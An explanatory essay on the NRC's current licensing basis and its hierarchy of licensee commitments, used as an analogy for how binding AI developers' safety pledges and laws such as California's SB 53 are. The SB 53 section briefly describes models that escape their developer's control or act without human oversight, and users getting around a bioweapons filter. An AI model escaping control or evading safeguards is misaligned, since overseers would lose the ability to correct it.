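# The NRC's current licensing basis and the binding commitments of AI developers

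## What the current licensing basis contains

The current licensing basis is the set of rules, licence terms, design information and written promises that applies to a particular nuclear power plant in the United States. The term comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses commercial reactors, inspects them and enforces the rules for running them. Much of the licensing basis legally binds the plant's operator, but the NRC also includes non-binding actions that the operator volunteered in writing to take. AI developers also publish safety promises of mixed legal standing. The NRC does not regulate AI, so any comparison is an analogy, but the agency has been sorting written promises by their legal force since the early 1990s.

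A company needs an operating licence to run a reactor, and the NRC calls the holder the licensee. The Atomic Energy Act caps a licence at 40 years. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, attributes the cap to "antitrust and financial reasons" rather than safety. The Act allows renewal, and each renewal can add up to 20 years under current rules. Nearly all operating US plants have renewed once, which takes them to 60 years. Several have renewed twice and may run to 80.

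### Why renewal needed a definition

When the NRC wrote its first renewal rule, in December 1991, it concluded that it had no reason to reassess everything in an old plant. Callan (1998), the agency's executive director for operations, later summarised the argument for the commissioners in *Staff and Industry Activities Pertaining to the Management of Commitments*. He recalled that the Commission had defended its everyday regulatory process as already providing an acceptable level of safety. Under formal controls, licensees had to document the basis for each change they made to their plants, and they needed the Commission's approval first if the change raised an "unreviewed safety question" or affected the plant's technical specifications.

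This argument did not cover ageing. The NRC had licensed the plants for 40 years, so perhaps nobody had fully considered problems that would appear only later. The renewal review therefore concentrates on ageing and carries the rest of the plant's existing terms forward. This works only if the licensee and the NRC can identify those terms, which the definition of the current licensing basis allows them to do. An applicant for renewal must show that it will manage the effects of ageing to maintain that basis through the extra years.

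The definition is in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 54.3 (10 CFR 54.3). The text dates from the revised renewal rule of 8 May 1995 and was amended once, in August 2007, according to the source note to *§ 54.3 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code. The version Callan quoted in 1998 differs in substance only in not mentioning Part 52, which covers a newer kind of combined licence. Callan pointed out that Part 50, the main body of rules for operating reactors, did not define the term, although people throughout the industry used it. The definition written for renewal therefore came to be used for plants in ordinary operation as well.

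### The definition, part by part

The current licensing basis consists of "the set of NRC requirements applicable to a specific plant" and the licensee's written commitments for complying with those requirements and staying within the plant's design basis. The commitments count only while they are "docketed and in effect". A commitment is docketed when it is in the NRC's official record for that plant.

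The requirements listed in the text begin with 16 parts of Title 10, including Part 50 on reactor licensing, Part 51 on environmental protection and Part 100 on siting. These regulations are general, while the items that follow are specific to a plant. Orders are directions that the NRC issues to licensees. Licence conditions are terms in the licence itself. Technical specifications, which are also part of the licence, set limits that keep safety equipment able to function. The NRC can also exempt a plant from a rule, and the exemption then becomes part of that plant's licensing basis. Two plants of the same design can therefore be subject to different requirements.

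The current licensing basis also includes design-basis information, which broadly describes what the plant's structures and systems must be able to do and the values that bound their design. The licensee records this information in the final safety analysis report, the main document the NRC relies on for its safety evaluation when it grants an operating licence. Under 10 CFR 50.71(e), the licensee must file revisions at least every 24 months to keep the report current as the plant changes. The revised document is called the updated final safety analysis report.

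The last component is the licensee's commitments. The definition lists the correspondence in which they usually arise: replies to NRC bulletins and generic letters, responses to enforcement actions, the NRC's own safety evaluations, and the event reports that licensees file. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011) describes a typical case. After the NRC wrote to the owners of pressurised water reactors about a general concern with the emergency sumps inside the containment building, one licensee committed to install new sump screens on two units and to change its procedures. Another licensee, seeking a licence amendment for the crane over its spent fuel pool, committed to lift heavy loads there only with an upgraded crane. Licensee staff and NRC project managers estimated for the auditors that each plant makes three to ten such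 commitments a year.

The definition lists these items without ranking them, which caused trouble. In 1992 NRC staff noticed that some commitments appeared nowhere in the safety analysis reports, so no formal process governed changes to them. By 1994 the staff had found that licensees were managing their commitments effectively through their own programmes. Yet many people at both the NRC and the licensees did not know when a licensee could change a commitment without going to the NRC, so most licensees reported every change, however trivial, to be safe.

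### Three levels and their change control

Callan answered with a three-level hierarchy, which the NRC (2000) then set out in a notice to every holder of a reactor operating licence. The levels differ mainly in change control, meaning the rules on who may alter an item and whether that person must get approval or give notice.

Obligations, the top level, are legally binding requirements that the NRC imposes through rules, orders and licences, including technical specifications and licence conditions. To change a term of its licence, a licensee must apply for an amendment under 10 CFR 50.90 and wait for the NRC's approval. Callan wanted the staff to reserve this level for matters of high safety or regulatory significance, because the NRC and the licensee must go through a formal review for each later change. If a licensee breaches an obligation, the NRC can issue a written Notice of Violation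 that identifies the requirement and describes how the licensee violated it.

The middle level holds mandated licensing-basis documents: the updated final safety analysis report, the quality assurance programme, the security plan and the emergency plan. The licensee writes them, but NRC rules determine what they must contain, how the licensee may change them and what it must report. 10 CFR 50.59 governs changes to the plant and procedures described in the safety analysis report, through a screening test that the licensee applies itself. The licensee must seek a licence amendment if a proposed change meets any of the test's criteria, which include causing more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, and departing from a method of evaluation in the report. A change that meets none of the criteria and leaves the technical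 specifications alone does not need prior NRC approval.

The NRC wrote the current test in 1999 because licensees had been applying the older criteria inconsistently. Under the test, a licensee may alter an element of an analytical method only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", and may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved it for that use. Without these limits, a licensee could make a safety margin look larger by changing only the calculation. A licensee that skips the test violates a regulation and can receive a Notice of Violation.

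The third level consists of regulatory commitments, which are explicit, docketed statements in which a licensee agrees or volunteers to take a specific action. Callan considered them suitable for matters in which the NRC staff have "a significant interest" but which warrant neither a binding requirement nor a place in the safety analysis report. The licensee writes the commitment, tracks it and may change it. Licensees usually follow NEI 99-04, a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation. The institute's licensing director sent the guideline to the NRC for acceptance (Pietrangelo 1999), and in 2000 the agency told licensees that it was an acceptable method. The NRC encouraged licensees to use it or similar controls but did not require them to.

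NEI 99-04 contains flowcharts that help a licensee decide whether a proposed change is important enough to safety, or of enough regulatory interest, to tell the NRC. No regulation requires the licensee to report the change. If a licensee fails to keep a commitment, the NRC can send a Notice of Deviation, which requests a written explanation, the corrective steps, their results and a completion date. A Notice of Deviation is milder than a Notice of Violation and is rarely used. NRC staff told the Inspector General's auditors in 2011 that the agency had issued none over an unfulfilled commitment since 2007.

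Callan placed a category below all three levels for information outside the licensing basis, such as a licensee's account of how it fixed a routine equipment fault. Without that category, every repair a licensee described in a letter to the NRC might look like a promise.

A promise can therefore belong to a plant's licensing basis without being legally enforceable. It belongs if it is on the docket and still in effect, but it becomes enforceable only if the NRC puts it into a rule, an order or a licence. The two conditions are easy to confuse, and one NRC branch chief told the auditors that commitments were enforceable because they were part of the licensing basis.

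A commitment does not bind the licensee, but it makes a binding order easier for the NRC to issue. The "backfitting" rule, 10 CFR 50.109, normally requires the NRC to carry out a formal analysis before it imposes a new requirement on an existing plant. The rule makes an exception for modifications that bring a plant "into conformance with written commitments by the licensee". Callan concluded that if a licensee failed to do what it had promised, the NRC could order it to complete the action without that analysis.

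### One promise at three levels

Emergency diesel generators power a plant's safety equipment when outside power fails. In one of the Inspector General's examples, a licensee requested enforcement discretion, asking the NRC to temporarily not enforce a requirement related to one of these generators. To support its request, the licensee committed to keep at least 25,000 gallons of usable fuel oil available for each generator, more than the plant normally had to hold. This amount included fuel in the day tanks and had to be available without a portable transfer pump.

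This was a temporary regulatory commitment. When the enforcement discretion ended, the commitment was no longer "in effect" and dropped out of the current licensing basis. If the NRC had wanted the higher figure to last, it could have granted a licence amendment on terms that required the licensee to write the figure into its updated safety analysis report, a practice that some NRC staff described to the auditors. It could also have put the figure into the licence. The table shows how the 25,000-gallon figure would be treated under each arrangement, assuming that 24,000 gallons would still exceed the plant's ordinary minimum.

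| Where the figure stands | How the licensee could lower it | What could follow if a generator had only 24,000 gallons |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory commitment (the actual case) | Evaluate the change under its own programme or NEI 99-04, and tell the NRC if the change is significant | A Notice of Deviation, requesting an explanation |
| Updated safety analysis report (hypothetical) | Apply the 50.59 test; seek an amendment if, for example, a generator becomes more than minimally likelier to fail | A Notice of Violation, if the licensee had changed the figure without the test |
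| Technical specification or licence condition (hypothetical) | Apply for an amendment under 50.90 and wait for approval | A Notice of Violation for the shortfall itself |

The generators need the same amount of fuel in every row. At the first level, the licensee decides whether 24,000 gallons is enough. At the second, the licensee decides within limits set by the NRC, and at the third, the NRC decides.

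### Part 53 and the rule changes of 2025 and 2026

Part 53 is a newer set of licensing rules, which the NRC designed to suit many reactor technologies and to make more use of risk analysis. It uses the term "licensing-basis information" and covers it through change control. The eCFR's *§ 53.1540 Updating licensing-basis information and determining the need for NRC approval* refers licensees to the sections that govern how they modify this information and when a change to the plant, its procedures, its programmes or its organisation needs approval. The section defines "change" and "departure from a method of evaluation", but it does not define "licensing-basis information" or mention voluntary commitments. The term therefore cannot simply replace "current licensing basis" in 54.3, whose list of regulations does not include Part 53. The test for changes of method is close to that of 50.59,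 but it also allows a licensee to use a method that an NRC-approved consensus code or standard permits.

The NRC is also revising its older rules. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the agency to revise its regulations wholesale. A separate order led the NRC (2025) to propose conditional sunset dates, on which certain regulations would lapse unless the agency extended them. The NRC lists this "Sunset Rule" as complete on 8 January 2026, with Parts 50 and 54 among those affected. The rule did not change the wording of the definition, and the text in force on 15 July 2026 still showed 2007 as its last amendment.

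The July 2026 proposal would change more. It would double the maximum renewal term to 40 years, so a plant now in its first renewal could reach 100 years of operation and one in its second could reach 120. At present a renewed licence takes effect immediately, and its term, the years left on the old licence plus 20 new ones, never exceeds the statutory limit of 40. A 40-year extension would break that limit, so the renewed licence could not take effect until the old one expired. A licensee might therefore hold it for many years while the plant continued to change. To address this, the NRC proposes that the licensee update the renewed licence to reflect the current licensing basis "as defined in 10 CFR 54.3", which would keep the definition and give it an additional use.

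The proposal would let licensees decide more under 50.59 without NRC approval. A licensee could use numerical risk estimates, such as the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accidents or malfunctions, provided the change also preserved safety margins and layered defences. It could also adopt new analytical methods without case-by-case approval if the NRC had approved its programme for checking their credibility.

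None of this was law by late October. The proposal was formally published on 16 July (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). Comments closed on 31 August, and the final rule was expected in December (Nuclear News, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, 2026). Another proposal, in September, would reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping and revise how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants, which the backfitting rule now governs (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a separate measure, on the use of government test data, as the first major reactor rule to become final under the order.

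## When a promise must become a requirement

NRC staff decide at which of the three levels a licensee's promise belongs, usually while they review a request such as an application to amend a licence. Their guidance is LIC-105, *Managing Regulatory Commitments Made by Licensees to the NRC*, an internal instruction first issued in 2003. When staff approve a request, they explain their reasons in a safety evaluation. The central rule in the fifth revision of LIC-105 (NRC, 2013) is that no part of the approval should rest on a commitment, because a commitment does not legally bind the licensee. If staff need to rely on a promised action, they must escalate it into an obligation or move it into a mandated licensing-basis document such as the updated final safety analysis report.

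The rule prevents a licensee from keeping an approval after dropping the promise it was based on. Suppose a licensee asks to keep its plant running for longer while a backup diesel generator is out of service, and NRC reviewers think this is safe only if the licensee modifies a circuit breaker. If they accept the modification as a commitment and grant the amendment, the licensee could later drop the modification under its own change process and still keep the longer outage time.

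### Grounds for escalation

Staff can also turn a promise into a requirement because of its importance to safety. In *Assessment of Regulatory Processes That Utilize Regulatory Commitments*, Giitter (2008), the head of the NRC's reactor licensing division, kept Callan's standard of high safety or regulatory significance and also listed matters that meet the regulatory criteria for technical specifications.

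An action might matter little to the plant as a whole and still be necessary for a particular approval. Under LIC-105, obligations include any action on which the staff base their finding of "reasonable assurance", their formal conclusion that the public will be safe. Staff can also choose to have the action written into a mandated document, which leaves the licensee free to make minor changes after applying the 50.59 test.

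The NRC's earlier position allowed more reliance on commitments. Taylor (1995), in *Nuclear Energy Institute's Guidance Document, "Guideline for Managing NRC Commitments"*, told the commissioners that a commitment was not an appropriate way to settle an issue that put adequate protection of the public in question, but acknowledged that the agency relied on commitments "in many instances to resolve safety-significant issues". The industry guideline he was describing included a step for commitments that the NRC had relied on instead of issuing an order. A licensee could change such a commitment before carrying it out, as long as it notified the NRC before the promised completion date.

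NRC staff can turn a promise into a requirement by adding a condition to the licence or by issuing a confirmatory order, which binds the licensee to do what it has already agreed to do. The promised action is then no longer a commitment. However, the NRC warned its project managers, the staff who handle each plant's licensing, that safety reports on licence renewal often still called such actions "commitments" after they had become licence conditions. A project manager who relied on that label could let a licensee change a binding requirement through the procedure for voluntary commitments.

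### The case for non-binding promises

The NRC could avoid the problem by making every important promise binding, and it once tried something similar. After regulatory failures at the Maine Yankee and Millstone plants in the 1990s, staff ran a pilot programme in which they added important commitments to some licences as conditions, listed in an appendix. Licensees then needed the NRC's approval to change any promise in the appendix, even a routine one. In 1998 Callan reported that the pilot had created "unwarranted administrative burdens", and the staff planned to abandon it.

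In LIC-105, the NRC argues that commitments, if staff handle them properly, add flexibility, improve efficiency and help the agency and licensees exchange information. It concludes that these advantages usually outweigh the concern that licensees are not "legally bound" by their commitments.

The evidence for flexibility and efficiency comes mostly from the 1990s. Taylor reported that licensees sometimes kept commitments that had proved ineffective because reopening them with the NRC would have taken too many resources. The Nuclear Energy Institute estimated that licensees were tracking 5,000 to 10,000 commitments for each plant, and the NRC agreed that many went beyond its requirements and could be relaxed without affecting safety. When six licensees tried the institute's guideline, NRC teams visited four of them, reviewed 50 to 100 commitments at each and largely agreed with the licensees'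 judgements. The benefit to information is harder to document, but a licensee would presumably write less freely to its regulator if any stated intention could become a licence condition.

The NRC reconsidered the practice in 2008 for reasons that went back to the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where severe corrosion was discovered on the head of the reactor vessel in 2002. Lochbaum (2011) reports in *NRC Doesn't Know the Meaning of Commitment*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that leaking borated water had eaten away more than six inches of metal and exposed the stainless steel liner. The licensee had committed in 1988, and again in 1999, to a programme for controlling this kind of corrosion. An NRC task force found that the agency had not followed its own guidance on reviewing changes to commitments and auditing licensees' programmes. The NRC replaced that guidance with LIC-105,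 under which a project manager audits each licensee's handling of its commitments every three years.

Some of the licensing staff then wanted to end the audits. They pointed out that commitments were not enforceable, that licensees could change them without approval, and that the audits had found no significant deficiencies. Their objection led the division to consider whether the NRC should use commitments less or replace them with something it could enforce.

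After the division assessed ten regulatory processes, Giitter answered that no change was necessary. The evidence varied by process. The staff searched NRC records for exemptions and found none that the agency had approved because of a commitment. They also searched approvals of relief requests, in which a licensee asks to depart from an engineering code. Few mentioned commitments, and those that did generally had other grounds for approval. For licence amendments, which change the licence itself, the staff quoted the guidance and judged it adequate but reported no search of actual approvals. The assessment therefore did not establish whether reviewers were following the guidance on amendments.

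### The 2011 audit

The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined how the NRC handled commitments in practice. Between October 2010 and May 2011, its auditors interviewed 54 NRC staff, along with people from the industry and a public interest group. They read all 88 reports the NRC had published on its commitment audits from January 2004 to February 2009, and they watched project managers carry out three more audits.

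People disagreed about what a commitment was. The auditors asked 33 people, including NRC staff and industry and public interest representatives, and 24% thought the NRC could enforce commitments. Some of the disagreement may have been about the word "enforce", since the NRC can respond to a broken commitment but cannot cite a violation. Some staff distinguished "big C" commitments from "small c" ones but gave contradictory definitions. Seven called a commitment a "gentleman's agreement" or "icing on the cake".

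Of 30 NRC staff, 27% said that regulatory decisions could be based on commitments. NRC managers told the auditors that staff should not base decisions on commitments, and did not know that some had. The auditors found three cases in which staff had done so.

In case A, a licensee wanted to change a technical specification on the calibration of equipment that monitors reactor power. The NRC wrote in its approval letter that the amendment was based on a commitment. A technical reviewer said the agency would not have accepted the request unless the licensee completed the promised action, and the former branch chief said the NRC might have issued an order if the licensee had not.

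In Commitment B, a licensee promised, after an evaluation connected with a power increase, to run its reactor at a lower power level than its licence allowed. NRC managers who had worked on the approval agreed they could imagine a safety problem if the licensee had not kept to the lower level. An NRC lawyer later confirmed that the agency should have used a licence amendment. Until it did, the reactor's legal power limit was higher than the limit the staff were counting on.

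Commitment C was the promise to modify a circuit breaker, made in support of a longer outage time for diesel generators. A technical reviewer and an agency lawyer both said that the amendment needed it. The auditors had not searched systematically for such cases, so the three examples show that misuse happened but not how often.

The NRC could not supply a figure either, because it had no systematic list of commitments. Project managers could not produce a complete list for a plant without the licensee's help, and the agency depended on licensees to report which promises they had carried out. In 2007 NRC inspectors found that a licensee had still not fulfilled a safety-significant commitment from 1979, and the agency sent a Notice of Deviation.

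Licensees may have received no further notices between 2007 and the Inspector General's audit simply because they were keeping their promises. That would fit the clean results of the three-yearly audits, which some staff had cited as an argument against holding them, but those audits were not a reliable check. About half of the project managers interviewed said they would not physically inspect whether a licensee had done the work, while every branch chief interviewed thought they should. Of 20 project managers, eight drew their samples only from searches of the NRC's document system, and four used only lists they had made themselves. In one audit that the Inspector General's team watched, the project manager missed a full year of commitments and, when told, saw no need to review them because the licensee carried out its own internal audits.

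Lochbaum saw the survey figures and the corrosion at Davis-Besse as evidence that the NRC did not take commitments seriously. Davis-Besse supports checking promises more clearly than it supports turning them into requirements. A binding requirement would have let the NRC cite a violation, but somebody would still have had to discover that the corrosion programme was not working.

### What the NRC changed

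The auditors recommended clearer instructions for the audits held every three years, better training, a search for misused commitments and, depending on what the search found, a tool for tracking them. The NRC created an online course and planned to require project managers to take it every two years. It also rewrote LIC-105 in September 2012 and again in September 2013.

The revised instruction adds two questions for each commitment that a project manager reviews in an audit:

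- Did it involve an action that was significant to safety?
- Did it involve an action that was necessary for the NRC to approve a licensing request?

If the answer to either question is yes, the commitment counts as "misapplied". The project manager records it in the audit report and tells the branch chief and the division's specialist on commitments, who help decide what to do. For each audit, project managers must sample at least ten commitments and read every safety evaluation for an amendment, exemption or relief request that the NRC has issued to the plant in the previous three years. The NRC estimated that one audit would take about 60 hours, including travel.

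The first 14 audits after staff received the new guidance, conducted from April to December 2012, found no misapplied commitments. The next audit described in *Status of Recommendations* (Leeds, 2013), the agency's reply to the Inspector General, found six at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. In April 2011, staff had relied on these commitments in finding that licence amendments for a power increase and for changes to a safety system were safe. The NRC took no further action because the licensee had done everything it promised. The 2008 assessment had not reported any search of licence amendments for misapplied commitments.

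Leeds concluded that misuse was "not pervasive". He noted that the commitments staff relied on were often short-term and already complete. He also reasoned that knowledgeable staff would get most approvals right, since 70 to 80% of those interviewed had understood commitments correctly. This is limited reassurance, because one reviewer who misunderstands the rule can misapply several commitments in a single approval, as the six at Limerick suggest.

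Part of the remedy was clearer wording. In April 2012 the NRC granted relief to the Farley and Braidwood plants "subject to" the licensees' supplying evaluations of any flaws that required them. The licensees had also labelled these evaluations regulatory commitments. Agency staff and lawyers agreed that "subject to" made the evaluations legally binding, but that the commitment label could confuse people. When Beaver Valley received the same relief in July, the project manager wrote that the evaluation was an obligation "not changeable under the licensee's commitment management program".

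The NRC refused to build a database of commitments. Leeds cited the Grand Gulf plant, where the licensee was tracking about 5,300 items as regulatory commitments, 77 of them open. Staff had estimated three to ten a year for each plant, so the licensee was presumably applying the term more broadly. Leeds argued that compiling and evaluating so many items for every plant would be impractical. The Inspector General had asked only for a way to track the commitments that mattered to safety or to an approval. But the NRC would have had to sort through the rest to find them, and it preferred to look for them in its audits. It agreed to open a tracking number whenever a misapplied commitment still needed work after an audit. Dingbaum (2013), in *Status of Recommendations*, accepted this for the Inspector General in November and closed the last of the recommendations.

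The new audit method is weakest on old commitments. The NRC considers misuse most likely among commitments made before the 1999 industry guideline, but its project managers read only the last three years of approvals. They also request the licensee's list of open commitments, so an audit could find a forgotten commitment from 1979 if it were still on that list.

The fifth revision of LIC-105 took effect on 16 September 2013. A later one may have replaced it, and it is uncertain whether project managers still carry out the three-yearly audits. Under the NRC's *Site Inspection for Plants with a Timely Renewal Application* (2023), inspectors separately check whether licensees have scheduled and completed the actions they committed to when renewing a licence. The NRC (2026) noted in April that Executive Order 14300 covers its guidance as well as its regulations, so the instructions on commitments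 could change again.

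## Which AI safety commitments are legally binding

AI developers do not need an operating licence, so no official record lists everything a developer has promised to do. Their safety commitments appear in blog posts, in joint declarations and, more recently, in documents that a law requires them to publish. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, does not use the NRC's terms, but by analogy the agency's way of sorting promises suggests five questions to ask about an AI safety commitment:

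- **Is it written and on record?** A licensee's promise must be docketed.
- **Is it still in effect?** The fuel-oil promise, for example, was only temporary.
- **What law gives it force?** A place in the licensing basis is not enough.
- **Who may change it?** This is the question of change control.
- **What follows a breach?** The NRC can send a Notice of Deviation or, for a legal requirement, a Notice of Violation.

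### Pledges without legal force

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities before release. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier AI frameworks, which describe how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set, but neither the Seoul promises nor the 2023 commitments carried a legal penalty.

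Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the newest American pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

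The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The dates make part of the accord easy to check, such as whether each company has an auditor on 1 January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies agreed only to "aim" for a first meeting of the board committee by the end of January.

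This accord resembles a regulatory commitment because the companies made it in writing to a government, but the White House has announced no power like the NRC's to order a company to do what it promised. Making the commitments binding would probably require new law. The accord mentions a possible later decision to "codify these steps into laws and regulations".

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common risk limits. Breaking a precise promise can embarrass a company even without a legal penalty, but a company that skips outside testing under the Paris Call can say that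 testing was not appropriate.

Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. Consumer-protection law generally prohibits deceptive statements, so a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may face a claim even if nobody required the safeguard. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

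### What SB 53 requires

California turned one of these voluntary practices into a legal duty. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's opening findings (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) that the major developers already published frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. The law resembles escalation, with one large difference: developers must have a framework and follow it, but they decide what to promise in it.

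The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the measures it takes in response, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks from using its models internally.

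The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

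When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must also send the Office summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

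Only the state attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or does not comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. The total could be higher if a court found several violations, but the Act does not specify how to count them. The penalty section also does not authorize the attorney general to stop a release. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

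The good-faith defence protects only a developer's statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, and only if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer reports that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and users later find a way around it. If the developer had tested the filter properly and believed the results, the statement would not violate the Act. But the defence would not excuse a developer for never installing a filter that its framework required.

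### A required document that no regulator approves

An SB 53 framework is similar to a mandated licensing-basis document, such as a plant's updated safety analysis report. The company writes it, the law determines which subjects it covers, and a company that ignores it breaks the law. A developer's voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable, but only while it is in the framework.

The NRC reviews a safety analysis report before it licenses a plant, but California does not approve a framework before the developer adopts it. The Act requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum standard. The attorney general can test a promise against the facts if it names a precise capability threshold and a particular safeguard, but has much less to enforce if the developer promises only to apply measures it considers suitable.

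This gives a cautious developer a reason to write vaguely. Nuclear licensees may be cautious too, but the NRC can refuse a request until the licensee supplies the detail. In California, a developer can release a model without anyone first approving its framework. Publication puts some pressure on developers to be specific, since customers, researchers and journalists can compare frameworks. But a developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted material for five years.

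The attorney general would also have to learn of a breach. The NRC inspects plants, but SB 53 sets up no inspection programme. It relies on companies' reports and on employees who come forward. Developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if those staff report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on the investigation.

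### Which models fall within the law

A framework under SB 53 only has to cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If so, the law's main duties may not apply to some of the world's most capable models.

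Whether a model counts as a frontier model under the Act depends on the total computation used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. For example, if a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the finished model a frontier model. If the second stage took only 1 × 10^25, the total would be 9 × 10^25 and the model would not qualify, however capable it was.

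Kaplan's figure therefore places a Claude model outside the Act only if Anthropic counted computing power the same way, including the original training run of any earlier model it built on. Developers could reasonably disagree about what else to count. For example, the Act does not mention the computing power a company uses to generate artificial training data or to run experiments it later abandons.

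A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one model above the threshold. Its smaller models are not subject to the same duties. The Act encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving those models. Its whistleblower protections are broader and cover catastrophic risk from general-purpose models of any size.

A developer can volunteer to apply its framework to models below the Act's threshold. Its promises about those models may not be enforceable, because the Act defines a framework by its purpose of managing catastrophic risk, and defines that risk by reference to models above the threshold. If so, they would be more like regulatory commitments, even though the state could enforce the same document for larger models. The attorney general might argue instead that a developer that extends its framework to smaller models must comply with the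 whole document.

The legislature anticipated that the definition might become outdated, so it required California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether to update it to cover models at the frontier. The department cannot change the threshold, so the gap would remain until the legislature acted.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the differences "minor but meaningful". One difference is the penalty, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. New York's law also lacks California's explicit protection for whistleblowers.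 Sources differ on whether it takes effect in March 2026 or 2027.

By July 2026, Illinois had followed with a law that Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) describes as the strongest in the country. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the three states' laws share much of their scope, definitions and core duties, and that Illinois's main addition is auditing. Audits could help with a weakness in California's law, which requires a developer to describe its approach to outside assessment but apparently doesn't require it to commission any. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

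The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more control over the substance of developers' commitments. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and the Act presumes that a model poses it if training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, so a model could fall under the European duties but not SB 53's main ones. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under its safety chapter, signatories write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. A developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

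### The federal testing framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for examining powerful models before release. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, developers would give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and would help choose those partners. The government uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones are covered.

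The administration presents the programme as cooperation. Section 3(c) of the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). In September the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

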